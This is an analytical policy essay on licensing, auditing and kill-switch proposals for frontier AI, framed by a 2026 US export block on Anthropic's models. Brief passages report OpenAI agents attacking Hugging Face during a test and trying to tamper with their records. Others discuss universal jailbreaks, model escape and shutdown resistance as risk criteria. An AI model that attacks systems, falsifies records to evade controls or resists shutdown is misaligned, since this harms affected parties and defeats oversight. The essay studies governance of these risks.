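Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously supply without one. He cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about products that might reach foreign military intelligence. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he named China and Russia. The letter did not mention cybersecurity.

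Using a model over the internet probably does not count as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user sees only answers, never the model's internal numbers. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought some of those answers might count as controlled information if they helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the whole model, regardless of what a user asked. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

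Lutnick signed the letter, but it is unclear whose technical judgement he relied on. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how CAISI's work supported the order of 12 June. Anthropic's brief summary does not include CAISI's data or the dates of its tests.

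The public also does not know whether the new classifier, Anthropic's promises or something else persuaded Lutnick to lift the controls. Fortune (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns. For GPT-5.6, neither the government's test nor its criteria for choosing partners are public.

### How well drug approval fits AI

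Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) stresses that approval regulation combines required tests with a veto based on the results. By this standard, the United States did not have approval regulation for AI in June 2026, because the executive order offered testing but no veto, and the export letter imposed a veto without specifying any tests.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone could simply copy the FDA's system. One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule, so changing the molecule makes a new drug. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model but pose different risks, and Fable 5 itself changed between 12 June and 1 July. A licence would have to cover the safeguards as well as the model, and specify which changes require new tests. Otherwise a developer could weaken a classifier after approval.

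A second problem is that the possible harms are ambiguous. Drug regulators know many of the ways a medicine can hurt people. For example, they routinely check for liver damage and can estimate its probability from trials. AI regulators have no comparable list of harms for a general-purpose model, and they cannot run a trial large enough to measure the probability of a catastrophe.

A harmful pill injures the patients who take it, but the risks from an AI model may also spread, because someone who finds a way around its safeguards can publish the method for anyone to use. Before Fable 5's release, testers spent thousands of hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 hours without success would rule out only rates above one discovery per 1,000 hours. If 1,000 equally skilled attackers then spent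 40 hours each, they could still expect to find as many as 40 jailbreaks, and posting just one online would let others use it.

Carpenter and Ezell add that many companies may share responsibility for an AI product. Anthropic trains Fable 5. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to it, and their customers build it into other software. A regulator that licenses only the developer may miss a danger that arises when other companies sell or use the model.

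Finally, a model can do harm before release, unlike an untested drug in a laboratory freezer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A regulator that copied only the FDA's power to approve drugs for sale would have acted too late to prevent that attack.

Carpenter and Ezell still think regulators could overcome some of these difficulties by learning from other AI rules and from better tests. The FDA also learned this way, and cancer researchers did much to shape its phased trials. A regulator might therefore begin by requiring tests, then add a veto for each danger once it can measure that danger reliably. AI shares some of the conditions that help the FDA. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so the regulator knows whom to watch. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies earn most from new products and so want to keep the regulator's trust, and the same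 is probably true of AI developers.

### What approval forces companies to find out

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that approval is valuable mainly because it forces companies to produce information. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a company would usually launch a product on weaker evidence than the regulator wants, so the regulator's veto makes it do more tests. The results also go into the drug's label, which the FDA must approve.

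A government could instead require tests and publish the results without having the power to block sales. But a company that can sell its product whatever the tests show has less reason to run a test that might produce bad results. Veto power also gives the regulator a practical reason to specify exactly how to run the test.

The Fable 5 review produced some information because Anthropic had to find out whether other models could do the same thing. But outsiders could not properly check the result without the details of Amazon's report and CAISI's tests. After the FDA's decision on aducanumab, by contrast, hospitals could read the agency statistician's objections and decide for themselves.

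### A licensing design

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes how a regulator could license frontier models in stages, through a process based mainly on the FAA's certification of aircraft. Licensing would apply to any model whose planned training exceeds a set amount of computing.

| Stage | What the developer supplies | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A description of the model, a timetable, a forecast of its abilities, and proof that agreed safety and security measures are in place | Grants or refuses permission to train |
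| During training | A plan of experiments to show that the model meets each requirement for release | Monitors the run and sets those requirements |
| After training | The results of the experiments | Verifies the experiments and checks the results against each requirement |
| Release and afterwards | Continuing safety and security measures | Issues a "deployment card" setting out the lawful conditions of use |

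For Fable 5, the regulator could have required that no jailbreak found in 5,000 hours of expert testing give attackers more help than models already on sale. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would not have broken this rule. Anthropic would have known the standard before launch, and Amazon would have known what would prove a violation.

But comparing each model with those already on sale could let the danger grow in small steps. If the regulator allowed each new model to be 20 per cent more useful to attackers than the last, ten approvals would allow a sixfold increase. The regulator would also need a fixed upper limit, and experts would disagree about where to set it.

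*Certified Safe* supports its choice of the FAA by noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. The record is still excellent, but the crashes show that certification can fail when the regulator does not know enough to question the company's assumptions. An AI regulator would be in a worse position because it could not draw on decades of accident investigations when writing its requirements.

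The paper acknowledges this difficulty. The major challenges it lists include writing a complete set of requirements, finding reliable experiments for each one, and stopping companies from using an unapproved model internally. It also says that the amount of computing may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Its most urgent recommendations are therefore to improve tests, begin specifying the conditions for release, and find ways to detect large training runs. Much of this work would be useful even if Congress never required a licence.

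### Objections to licensing

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the 2026 review was in effect a licensing system. Nobody outside the government knew what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough, so officials could punish companies they disliked. Cato thinks this risk is especially high for AI because people use it to create speech. A developer that needs an official's goodwill might train its model to avoid criticising the government, even if nobody orders the developer to do so.

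The circumstances made it easy to suspect retaliation, but they do not show that the Commerce Department acted for political reasons. Rozenshtein writes that Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. But the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the regulator to named risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and barring it from considering the opinions a model expresses. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but concedes that a system created by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. Some evidence about cyberattacks would have to stay secret, although a judge could examine it in private. These protections would not remove political pressure entirely. The FDA followed a public procedure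 for aducanumab and still overruled its advisers.

Delay also does harm. Anthropic says it had to recall a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and warns that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Withdrawing Mythos 5 took a tool away from defenders as well as possible attackers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the withdrawal weakened the cyber defences of American allies.

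A short review with a deadline would do much less harm. If a company releases a model every four months and each waits 30 days for approval, customers get each model a month later but still get a new one every four months, as long as the company can work on the next model during the review. Defenders could also get early access during the review, as envisaged in the executive order. A ten-month review, the usual length at the FDA, would be much harder to justify because the company might have two newer models ready before the regulator finished reviewing the first.

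Licensing could also protect large companies from competition. If the tests and paperwork cost $5 million, they would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but would make a $500,000 model eleven times as expensive. *Certified Safe* addresses this by proposing licences only for models above its computing threshold, whose developers can usually afford the tests. But as training becomes more efficient, the regulator may have to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models, and smaller companies would then need licences too. The regulator could do some of the testing at public expense.

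Small companies may also have less influence over how a regulator uses its power. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm this and told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it did not clearly stand to gain from the shutdown, but in another case a rival might make the complaint. A regulator that tested every model by the same published method would have less reason to rely on private warnings.

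### Which faults belong to licensing

Any licensing system will sometimes keep a useful model from the public, and requiring stronger safeguards will block some harmless uses. Suppose one programming request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of those but also blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will block about 100 harmless requests for each malicious one. Published criteria would let people debate whether this trade-off is worthwhile, but would not remove it.

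Licensing also cannot easily control models made in other countries. If Kimi K2.7 can write the same exploit as Fable 5, an American licence for Fable 5 does little to keep that exploit from attackers. The R Street Institute, another think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. A developer's servers are such a chokepoint, since Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours, but a model that people have downloaded has none.

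Licensing does not have to involve the surprise, the unstated test and the lack of any official explanation seen in this case. The FDA tells companies what evidence it wants before they apply, and a company can contest a refusal. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not assure the company that the model could stay on sale. Anthropic then had to negotiate with the same department that had imposed the controls. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models and Cato distrusts that power, but both want Congress to replace private letters with rules that apply to every company.

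If a jailbreak let thousands of people attack power grids, officials would need to act at once, so Congress could not solve the problem just by requiring a full hearing before every suspension. Similarly, aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX before investigators had established why the second one crashed. A law could allow immediate suspensions but make each order expire after, say, 14 days unless the regulator gave the developer its evidence and explained which published requirement the model had failed. The developer could then appeal to an independent panel. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June, but by 26 June it would have had to show what Amazon's technique let people do that models already on sale did not, or let Fable 5 return.

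The executive order's voluntary scheme does not provide these protections, and it may not be entirely voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they do not follow the order's pathway. A developer that cooperates has no published standard that would guarantee its release, and a developer that refuses does not know what it would have to prove to avoid another letter.

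## Audit laws, and bills that would let governments block an AI model

In June 2026, the Commerce Department blocked Claude Fable 5 without publishing any test that the model had failed. By contrast, Illinois's SB 315, enacted in mid-2026, requires the largest frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year but gives nobody the power to stop a model, whatever the auditors find. Several proposals in Congress would give the federal government that power.

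### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply only to those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

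A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, that eight other models could write the same code, would therefore probably not have helped under this definition.

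The audits start on the same date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties and assesses its internal controls. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but may forbid copying or require the auditor to read it on site. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

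The auditor therefore checks the developer against a framework the developer wrote. The law requires the framework to explain how the developer sets its danger thresholds but sets no minimum, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass every audit. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic already has one framework for California's SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one.

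Developers also choose their auditors. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but a developer can hire a different firm the next year. Suppose five firms offer audits, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a particular breach. If their errors are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one would miss it, and a developer that knew the firms well might pick that one.

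If the auditor finds a breach, they have to explain it in the report and recommend improvements. The state attorney general can sue a developer for violations such as failing to follow its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a developer that only just qualifies, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns companies that audit findings may also become evidence in other lawsuits, which could cost them much more.

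The law covers some dangers that arise before release, because large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but most types of incident count only if they cause injury, death or catastrophic damage. The attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on those grounds. It might have qualified as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, since OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their records. But the state would also have had to show that this behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

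### Other states and the European Union

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Cooley noted in July 2026 that neither law required independent audits. California has passed more AI laws since then, and Anthropic used language from them in its own bill.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that New York's law doesn't protect whistleblowers, while Illinois's law protects them more than California's does. Illinois requires large developers to let safety staff raise concerns anonymously, update them every month on its response, and tell directors about the concerns every quarter. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the Hugging Face attack had no guarantee that the board would hear of their warning.

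The European Union's AI Act is stronger than any of these, and its threshold of 10^25 calculations is a tenth of the Illinois figure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks before release and, in most cases, to bring in outside evaluators.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the examination raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer for more safeguards without having to prove that the model is dangerous. It can also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

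### Four proposals in Washington

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, want to combine audits with a power to block AI models. Under their FRONTIER Act, licensed "independent verification organisations" would continually assess the largest developers, according to BillTrack50. The commerce secretary could suspend a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), published by Rep. Trahan's office.

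The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress.

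| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Who must prove what | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | An imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary | The secretary must make a written finding, or a preliminary one for a provisional order | Suspend or restrict development, internal use or release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A serious incident outside structured testing | DHS, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | DHS must point to an incident that has happened | Order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
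| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A model that meets the definition of superintelligence | Congress, through the ban itself, and later a new agency | Nobody has to prove that a particular model would do harm | Ban its release, and pause advanced AI development until the agency exists |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people | A federal judge in Washington | Commerce must persuade the judge | Halt the model's release or use |

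None of these was law at the end of November 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, when any unfinished bill lapses. Democrats will then control both houses, but a public affairs professor quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

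The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also stop states from imposing new requirements for audits, risk transparency and incident reporting, which could displace the Illinois audits. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep stronger laws, but a week later she had not published the text.

Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It would let the government act only after a failure in a system that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

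The Sanders-Casar bill avoids the need to prove that a model is dangerous, but it creates a dispute over what counts as superintelligence. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Current models already speed up AI research to some extent, and OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems in July. If a model needed to meet only one criterion, the ban would cover systems that companies use today. If it had to meet them all, developers and evaluators would argue about the hardest one to test, which is probably resistance to shutdown.

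### How high Anthropic's bar is

Anthropic's draft sets its damage threshold at $1 billion and 50 people. Illinois uses the same figures, and so does the FRONTIER Act, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. But under the draft, the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Commerce would have to convince a judge of the danger, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. If the draft also limited export controls, Commerce could not have stopped Fable 5 with a letter.

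Having a judge decide would protect developers from the kind of secret decision Anthropic faced in June. But the legal standard Baker Botts describes specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely it must be. Suppose one evaluator estimates a 1 in 100 chance that a model will cause harm that large within a year, and another estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance. A judge who required the harm to be more likely than not wouldn't halt the model on either estimate, while one who asked only whether the risk was foreseeable might halt it on either.

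Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on this scale. The power could still be useful because the draft concerns foreseeable risks, but Commerce would have to rely on tests and arguments to use it. Outside evaluators would help by reviewing each developer regularly and reporting any imminent risk of these kinds to Commerce within 72 hours.

### Amodei's five principles

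On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger rules than those in his company's draft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls them an early outline of possible legislation. The first principle would require a company to assess the risks before it trained a new frontier model or used it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The second would require testing by the government or by organisations it licenses. If a model posed an "unacceptable risk", the government could follow a defined procedure to block both its release and its internal training.

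The third principle would place independent evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the same access as employees. The fourth is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. No one could use a much more capable model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The fifth would let a qualified agency set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without adequate safeguards. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed summary, notes that the agency would not have to show an imminent risk.

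The fifth principle shifts the burden of proof to the developer, whereas Anthropic's draft leaves it with the government. Amodei has not defined an unacceptable risk, a "significantly" more capable model, or the thresholds, so two evaluators could accept all five principles and still disagree about whether to block a particular model.

If each generation of models helps to build the next, a 90-day waiting period allows at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day period about six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety work. A wait of that length would allow up to 26 generations a year. A fixed wait does not limit how much each generation improves on the last, so it would slow an intelligence explosion only if developers could not make up for having fewer generations by making larger improvements in each.

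Amodei also wants federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm even when they comply. The Supreme Court's Roundup ruling took the opposite approach.

### OpenAI's thresholds

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each capability threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

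OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to measure capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each correct next piece of text. For example, if a model gives three correct pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

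Developers' perplexity scores are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into pieces differently. If one model splits a page into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 8, a second model that gives the whole page the same probability but splits it into 150 pieces has a perplexity of 4. A regulator could correct for this by measuring the score per letter, but only if everyone used the same test pages.

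InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that comparison is difficult and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

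The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, and it lets the limits rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, considers such movable limits a fancy way of having none. That goes too far, because a threshold that stopped a developer until it could monitor its model would be a limit. But someone other than the developer would have to judge whether the monitoring was good enough.

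### Too weak or too strong

Casar and Sanders want a ban instead of a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, who thinks nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Yoon is right that the waiting period alone wouldn't stop this acceleration, but strict thresholds under the fifth principle could.

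Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have a more basic objection. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so judging models one by one would give companies a stamp of approval while they carried on. This is a strong argument against treating a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker one for a ban, which would still require tests to decide which models were too capable.

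Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted is the October draft, which would override some state laws and restrict the government's power to block models. Amodei says he will make passing his principles one of his top priorities, and Bullock wants to see whether Anthropic supports a strong bill once somebody writes one.

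People who want less regulation fear that Anthropic would benefit from these rules. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut a model down. He also expects established companies to write the rules and keep others out. Hot Air quotes a critic who says Anthropic's draft would cover models trained with 10^25 calculations, about 1 per cent of what the leading models now use. But the June framework behind the draft applied only to developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, which would exempt small companies.

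Critics also point out that American rules would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. Two 90-day waits could take half a year off that lead if all work on new capabilities stopped, but the loss would be smaller because developers could continue with older models. Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers too, by blocking exports of chips and remote access to data centres. His plan therefore depends partly on controls that the Chinese government will try to evade.

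### Voluntary checks

American developers have made promises that no court can enforce. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but thinks the public would be at risk if even one company abandoned its commitments.

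Embedded evaluators are further along. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have worked at Anthropic since mid-October with access similar to employees'. They can see problems during training that an annual auditor would find months later, if at all. thezvi thinks the developers have given evaluators less than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

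Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for an agency that can issue orders. Anthropic does not employ METR's researchers, so they are more independent than the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA, but they still need Anthropic's permission to work there. METR also assesses OpenAI, so a problem its methods miss could go unnoticed at both companies. The FRONTIER Act would have a congressional watchdog report every year on whether the licensed evaluators were still independent of the industry.

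Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body. It could agree on a shared set of test pages for measuring perplexity, or on what counts as reliable monitoring. But members could ignore any standard they disliked unless a law required them to follow it.

### When evaluators disagree

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the developer disagrees. A second evaluator then agrees with the developer. The table shows what would probably happen under each scheme.

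| Scheme | Evaluator and developer disagree | Two evaluators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The model stays in use, and the audit covers only the developer's compliance | The developer needs only one auditor and chooses which |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can examine the model and ask for limits | The Commission decides, and the developer can go to court |
| FRONTIER Act | The model stays in use unless the commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | The secretary decides whom to believe |
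| AI Kill Switch Act | The model stays in use until an incident occurs | The same |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The ban applies only if the model meets the definition | An agency or court has to interpret the definition |
| Anthropic's draft | The evaluator alerts Commerce if the risk is imminent, and the model stays in use unless a judge halts it | The judge hears both, and doubt favours the developer |
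| Amodei's principles | Above a threshold, the developer must meet the safety requirements first | The agency decides, by a procedure not yet written |
| OpenAI's thresholds | The developer must demonstrate its safeguards, to someone not yet named | Undecided |
| White House Accord | The developer decides | The developer decides |

Only the last two proposals, Amodei's and OpenAI's, would make a developer wait during a dispute about safeguards. Under most of the others, the model stays in use during the dispute, so the developer gains by prolonging it.

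A law could also specify how many objections are enough to block a model. Suppose each evaluator misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and objects to 10 per cent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If one objection is enough, two evaluators miss 4 per cent of the dangerous models but block 19 per cent of the safe ones. If both must object, they block 1 per cent of the safe models but miss 36 per cent of the dangerous ones. Without such a rule, an official who receives two conflicting reports has to decide whether one objection is enough, already knowing which company the decision affects.

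## Who gains, who bears the risk and who decides

An official who has to choose between two evaluators' reports will hear from the company that built the model. The people the model might harm are harder to identify, and most will never know about the decision.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) uses a model of three roles that he had developed with the philosopher Hélène Hermansson: people exposed to a risk, people who benefit from it and people who decide on it. An analyst works out who has which role, looks for ethically troubling combinations, and then weighs the risks and benefits for individuals as well as in total. A mountaineer has all three roles, which is rarely a problem. It is more troubling when the people who decide also benefit while others bear the risk.

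| Person exposed | What they gain | Who else gains | Who decides | Can they refuse the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient taking a new drug | Possibly better health | The drug company | The regulator, then the doctor and patient | Usually |
| Airline passenger | A fast journey | The airline and the manufacturer | The manufacturer and regulator, then the passenger | Yes, by not flying |
| Offshore worker | Wages | The operator and its customers | The operator, if the regulator accepts its safety case | Only by giving up the job |
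| Reactor's neighbour | Electricity, and perhaps local jobs | The utility and its distant customers | The utility and the regulator | Only by moving |
| Person affected by frontier AI who never uses it | Perhaps cheaper goods or new medicines | The developer, its investors and its users | Mostly the developer | No |

Being able to refuse a risk helps people only if they know about it. Passengers on the first 737 MAX to crash could have chosen not to fly, but even the pilots did not know that the plane had MCAS, an automated flight-control system.

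Consent matters because people value risks and benefits differently. A patient with pancreatic cancer may accept a drug that a healthier person would refuse. When people cannot refuse, someone else decides for them, and they can end up worse off even if the total benefits exceed the total harm. For example, a project might give a million customers $100 each and do $50,000 of harm to each of 1,000 neighbours. The benefits are twice the harm, but the neighbours bear all the harm. If every customer gave up $60, each neighbour would receive $60,000 and everyone would be better off. Compensation works only when money can make up for the harm, which it cannot do for someone who dies.

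### Voluntary and involuntary risks

Starr, an American engineer, tried to measure how much consent affects the risks people accept in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had found an acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident statistics would reveal what people accept. He plotted the risk of death from various activities against their estimated benefits and concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.

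The data do not support such a precise figure. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, point out that Starr based his line for involuntary risks on four points: cars, airlines, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. When they refitted the lines without it, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, and voluntary risk with the power of 1.8. On these lines, doubling the benefit changes the ratio between the two risks by a factor of about 18, and the lines eventually cross. Otway and Cohen did not trust their own lines either, because they had too few points to fit one reliably. The estimated benefit of electricity alone could be $1,000 or $100 per person, depending on the method.

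They also objected that accident records show how dangerous an activity was, whereas people choose according to how dangerous they think it is. And someone who takes a dangerous job because no other job is available has not shown that the danger is acceptable.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein surveyed people about risks. How people ranked the risks depended in large part on how much they dreaded the harm and how uncertain the risk seemed. When researchers repeated the survey in the United States almost 40 years later, the ranking had hardly changed, but dread depended more on whether people could choose and control the risk.

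People care about consent, but nobody has established how much. British regulators usually allow workers to face ten times as much risk as members of the public, with upper limits of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public.

### When a company cannot pay for the damage

People who never agreed to a risk can at least sue if it harms them, and the prospect of paying damages should make companies careful. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed why the threat of a lawsuit deters too little when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have.

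Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million. A precaution that halves the risk is therefore worth $500 million a year to society and $5 million to the developer. If the precaution costs $8 million a year, the developer will leave it out.

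This assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. The precaution would then remove the developer's whole expected liability of $10 million instead of half, so spending $8 million on it would make sense. But the developer would still refuse a precaution costing $20 million. A negligence rule also requires a court to know what proper care is, and experts on frontier AI disagree about that.

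Limited assets can also encourage companies to start projects that are not worth the danger. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

Liability works better for smaller disasters. The largest developers could probably pay for $1 billion in damage, the threshold for catastrophic property damage under Illinois law. Crowell & Moring describe two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

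For larger disasters, Shavell suggests that the threat of prison may deter people when the prospect of losing their assets does not. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Such penalties might make employees more careful but could also lead them to hide mistakes.

### Five developers and one dangerous step

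The risk also depends on how many companies can act alone. Suppose *n* developers are each considering the same step, such as letting a model design its successor without supervision. The step is in fact unsafe, but each developer wrongly judges it safe with probability *p*. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If five developers each have an error rate of 10 per cent and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. To bring that chance down to 10 per cent, each developer would need an error rate of about 2 per cent.

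The assumption that developers err independently is a strong one. They read the same research, hire one another's staff and use similar tests, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. The chance that at least one of the five errs would be 50 per cent if no two ever erred together and 10 per cent if all five always did. In the second case, though, all five would take the dangerous step at once.

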